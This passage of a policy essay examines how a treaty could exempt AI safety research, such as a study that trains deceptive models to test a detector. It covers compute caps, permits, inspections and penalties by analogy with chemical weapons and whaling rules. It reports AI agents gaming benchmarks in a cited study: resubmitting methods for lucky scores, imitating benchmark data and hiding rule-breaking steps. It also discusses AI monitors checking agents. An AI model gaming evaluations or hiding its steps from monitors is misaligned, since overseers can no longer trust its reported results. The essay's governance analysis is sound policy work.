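Chen and colleagues ran a check like this, using tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But they rejected a method only if it made the model significantly worse, so a method that made the model much more capable would have passed. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a reviewer of an exemption should look for gains as well as losses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) leaves open how often methods that reduce hallucination also strengthen abilities a model could use to scheme, and results from such reviews would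 help answer that.

The detector itself would probably pass, because it only reads the models. The greater risk is that the agents will learn to train models better while making hundreds of them.

### Limiting the total amount of training

The company plans to train two groups of deceptive models and try the old detector on one group and the new detector on the other. The number of models it needs depends on how small a change it wants to be able to detect. A standard formula for the size of each group is:

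n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Each group needs about 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d² models, where p is the failure rate and d is the change in it. The factor of 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, both common choices. With a failure rate near 10%, detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes 15.7 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 565 models in each group. The company expects to use 10²¹ FLOP on each model.

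| Change to detect | Models in each group | Both groups | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 565 | 1,130 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 7,060 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 point | 14,130 | 28,260 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |

Halving the size of the change that a study is designed to detect quadruples the training it requires. A company that wanted an excuse to train more could therefore choose to look for a smaller change, just as Japan's whaling scientists could justify a larger sample by looking for a smaller change in the pregnancy rate.

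Each run uses a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. A limit on single runs would therefore miss all four versions of the study, even though the 2-point version uses more than twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3. A yearly cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on the company's exempt training would catch all of them, just as the one-tonne rule applies to a state's Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The cap would do little harm to the smallest version, because the company could stay within it by training 500 models in each group and still detect a change of 5.3 points.

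The comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because small batches of nerve agent add up to a large stock, while small models don't add up to a large one. A cap on the total is still useful because knowledge of which training methods work does accumulate, and the cap limits how long the AI agents can search for better methods.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no rule that adds up separate runs, but its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many models to find the best settings. An inspector could argue that 1,130 runs planned by the same agents are one search. The company would answer that it was comparing two detectors, not looking for the best settings. If the inspector won, the study would count as a single run above 10²⁴ FLOP and need an exception. Otherwise it would need no approval. The version of the training article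 on the If Anyone Builds It website doesn't add up runs either.

The paper's draft does forbid a state to break up a cluster to escape monitoring, or to move unmonitored chips from site to site. These rules would slow the company, because the largest cluster it could keep unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take more than two years to train 1,130 models. But a monitored cluster of 1,600 H100s could train them in about eight days, and each run would still be too small to need approval. A drafter could close this gap with one sentence: "Training runs that serve the same research question, or that build on one another's results, count as one run."

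A company could try to evade that rule by dividing one research question into several, or by spreading the work among subsidiaries. A cluster of applications just below the cap, all using the same code, would be a reason to look closer.

No cap on computation would have caught the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a similar chip, half an hour of training takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If each of the 1,601 sessions monitored in the study included one such run, the total would be about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train three of the invented company's models. Yet the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A training method is therefore more like a bacterial culture, which can be grown from a small sample, than a stock of nerve agent.

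### Choosing the site and granting the permit

The Chemical Weapons Convention confines production for protective purposes to two declared sites in each country. The equivalent for AI safety research would be a declared cluster with no internet connection, separate from the one a company uses to train its products. It could be in the company's building, at a cloud provider or in a government laboratory. The company's building would be the cheapest, but the company would control the records. A government laboratory would make cheating harder, though companies would worry about their secrets and few governments have enough chips.

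Someone outside the company should test the isolation before the agents start, whoever hosts the work. Anthropic's staff presumably thought their misconfigured test environment was closed. If the exempt agents later share chips or storage with a product team, the separation has failed.

The whaling record is a strong argument against letting an AI company approve its own exemption requests. The company's home government would be somewhat better, but it might want its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. An independent body with the power to refuse requests would be the safest choice.

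That body would also have to be quick. Even the 30-day review in the If Anyone Builds It version of the treaty would be a long wait for eight days of computing. A two-week deadline, with written reasons for any refusal, would be fairer to applicants. But a missed deadline should not count as approval, because an overworked office would then approve the requests it had no time to read. If the body approves almost all requests unchanged, someone should check whether it is reading them.

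### Declarations and inspections

The detector company could declare its plans before each study and its actual work afterwards, as the operator of a Schedule 1 chemical site does for each year. The plan would specify the number of models, the computation for each, the change the company wants to detect and when the agents must stop. The report would include every run, even those that failed or that the agents abandoned.

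The company may not know everything its agents did, because the agents may write the records of their own work. The older treaties did not have this problem, since people keep the records in a chemical laboratory. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 sessions, or about 38, and their monitoring may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid steps that broke the rules.

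Resubmission could easily produce a false success in the invented study. Under the formula, a useless change to the detector has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. If the agents repeated the same test 28 times without disclosing it, they would have about an even chance of getting at least one such result.

Some of the safeguards Chen and colleagues used would suit a treaty. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the results. Separate AI monitors then checked the code against the paper and blocked any method that did not match. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again. But the monitor that approved the code was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. A treaty should require a different model as the monitor, with people checking a sample of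 its decisions, since a model might miss tricks that it would use itself.

Inspectors could also compare the training the company declares with what its chips could have done. A cluster of 1,600 H100s can carry out about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. If it ran at full speed for that long and the company declared only 1.1 × 10²⁴, inspectors should ask about the rest. Some of it may legitimately have gone to running the agents, which need computation to read and write code, so the company would have to record that use separately.

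Scher and colleagues also list rerunning declared work to check whether it gives the same result. Rerunning 30 of the company's 1,130 runs, chosen at random, would add less than 3% to the computation. If the company had falsified a tenth of its runs, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning would not reveal runs that the company had left out of its declaration. To find those, inspectors would need the chip records and access to other sites at short notice. The draft gives a government 24 hours to let inspectors in after the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection.

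### Applying the whaling court's seven elements

A reviewer could judge the detector study by the seven elements that the International Court of Justice used for JARPA II.

| Element | How the detector request does |
|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods (here, training new deceptive models and letting AI run the work) | Poorly, until the company explains why it can't use existing models or have people run a smaller study |
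| Scale | Reasonable for a 5-point change; the 2-point version needs a special reason |
| Choice of sample sizes | The formula is sound, but the plan doesn't explain the choice of change or the use of two groups |
| Target compared with actual numbers | Unknown until work starts; stopping at 400 models and still claiming to be on course would count against it |
| Time frame | Good, if the permit ends with the last planned model |
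| Scientific output | Good, if the company must report the result even when the new detector is no better |
| Cooperation with related research | Good, if outside evaluators can try the detector on deceptive models of their own |

Using two separate groups of models is the weakest part of the plan. A detector doesn't change the model it reads, so the company could try both versions on the same models. It would then need at most about 565 models to detect a 5-point change, which would take 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well under a cap of 10²⁴. Separate groups would make sense only if the new method also changed how the company trained the models. Japan lost its whaling case partly because it had not looked into similar alternatives.

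Unlike the court, a reviewer of AI research should also consider whether the aims are worth pursuing. Detecting a 2-point change takes about six times as much training as detecting a 5-point change. If the company planned to screen thousands of models with the detector, the extra precision might be worthwhile. If it wanted to protect one large model, measuring the failure rate for small models very precisely would do little to show whether the detector worked on the large one.

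### Penalties

A fine may not deter a company if the forbidden finding is worth more than the fine. Taking away the benefit would work better, and the treaty could do this by banning the company from using the results of undeclared runs in any product, much as the rules on endangered species restricted what Japan could do with sei whale meat. The ban would be hard to enforce once the staff knew the method, so it should also cover any model the company trained with that method, whoever owned it.

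Smaller breaches need smaller penalties, or companies will hide their mistakes. A company that declares a run late might be fined, while one that fails to declare runs might lose its permit. Getting the permit back should depend on steps the company can take, such as opening its records and letting inspectors repeat the runs. Syria's case showed how awkward it is to demand a complete account that nobody may be able to give.

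Scher and colleagues go much further. Their Executive Council could require a country to give up AI hardware and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, other governments could sabotage or bomb the facilities. These measures are meant to stop an attempt to build superintelligence, so threatening them over a badly run detector study would not be credible. If a treaty offered only warnings and air strikes, most breaches would probably go unpunished.

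### Where the comparison with weapons and whales breaks down

Inspectors can verify that a government has destroyed a tonne of nerve agent by watching it happen, but they can't verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model, because it may have copied the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) beforehand. Findings can be copied too, and Chen and colleagues put their code and benchmarks online, which is usually good scientific practice. A treaty that rewards publication, as the court did in the whaling case, may therefore spread methods the ban was meant to contain. The company could publish the detector's failure rate and share its method for making deceptive models only with approved evaluators.

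The timetables of older treaties, such as the 180 days' notice for a new Schedule 1 site, are also too slow. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A lab could release three more models during one notice period. Scher and colleagues shortened some deadlines for this reason, so a government would have five days to answer another's concerns, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

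Caps on computation would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, in two years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The one-tonne limit on nerve agent does not have to be lowered over time, because a given amount stays equally deadly.

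The weapons treaties mainly restrain governments, while companies do most of the leading AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines what this would mean in the United States. A scheme to classify dangerous research could count as prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An approval system would mainly face limits on how agencies make rules. *Governing AI R&D* still recommends both policies. Companies are easier to control than states in one way, because a government can search a company's offices with a warrant but not another government's.

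### Should safety research have an exemption at all?

Opponents argue that any exemption will become the main route for the banned work, as research permits did for Japan's Antarctic whaling. AI companies would have a stronger motive to use an exemption this way, because a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. They could also describe much of their ordinary development as safety work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a programme in which each generation of AI agents researches how to align the next, more capable one. It would be hard to exempt this programme without also permitting companies to build the next model.

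Real safety research can do harm too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for closely controlling models would also help people who wanted to misuse them. It suggests that technical papers include a short assessment of this risk, but does not recommend giving up on alignment. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but it opposes stopping the research, partly because badly aligned systems already hurt people.

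Supporters of an exemption reply that a ban without one would stop the research that might make the ban unnecessary. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues depends on that research to end its restrictions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that slower development helps safety research because if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. A ban on new models would give them more time with the existing ones, but that time would be partly wasted if they could not run experiments.

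Governments could also direct effort towards safety without writing a broad exemption. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research. The following month IFP, a US think tank, proposed a form of pacing in which governments would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and give companies that crossed them incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, defences or useful applications. Nobody would have to prove that every experiment is safety research, but incentives are weaker than a ban, and a company far ahead of its rivals might ignore them.

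The opponents are right to oppose a general exemption for safety research, because the benchmark studies give reviewers no reliable way to recognise such research by its label. Their case is weaker against a permit that covers one question and has a cap on the total, an end date and a check for capability gains. The detector company could do its work under such a permit without training anything close to a leading model.

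The usefulness and the risk of a narrow permit still depend on whether results from small models apply to large ones. If they don't, the company could use 10²⁴ FLOP to build a detector that fails on large models. If they do, any ways the agents find to make small models more capable may also work on large ones. Chen and colleagues found that safety methods carried over to models a few times larger, but they did not test whether accidental capability gains would. Governments could make testing this a condition of the first permits.
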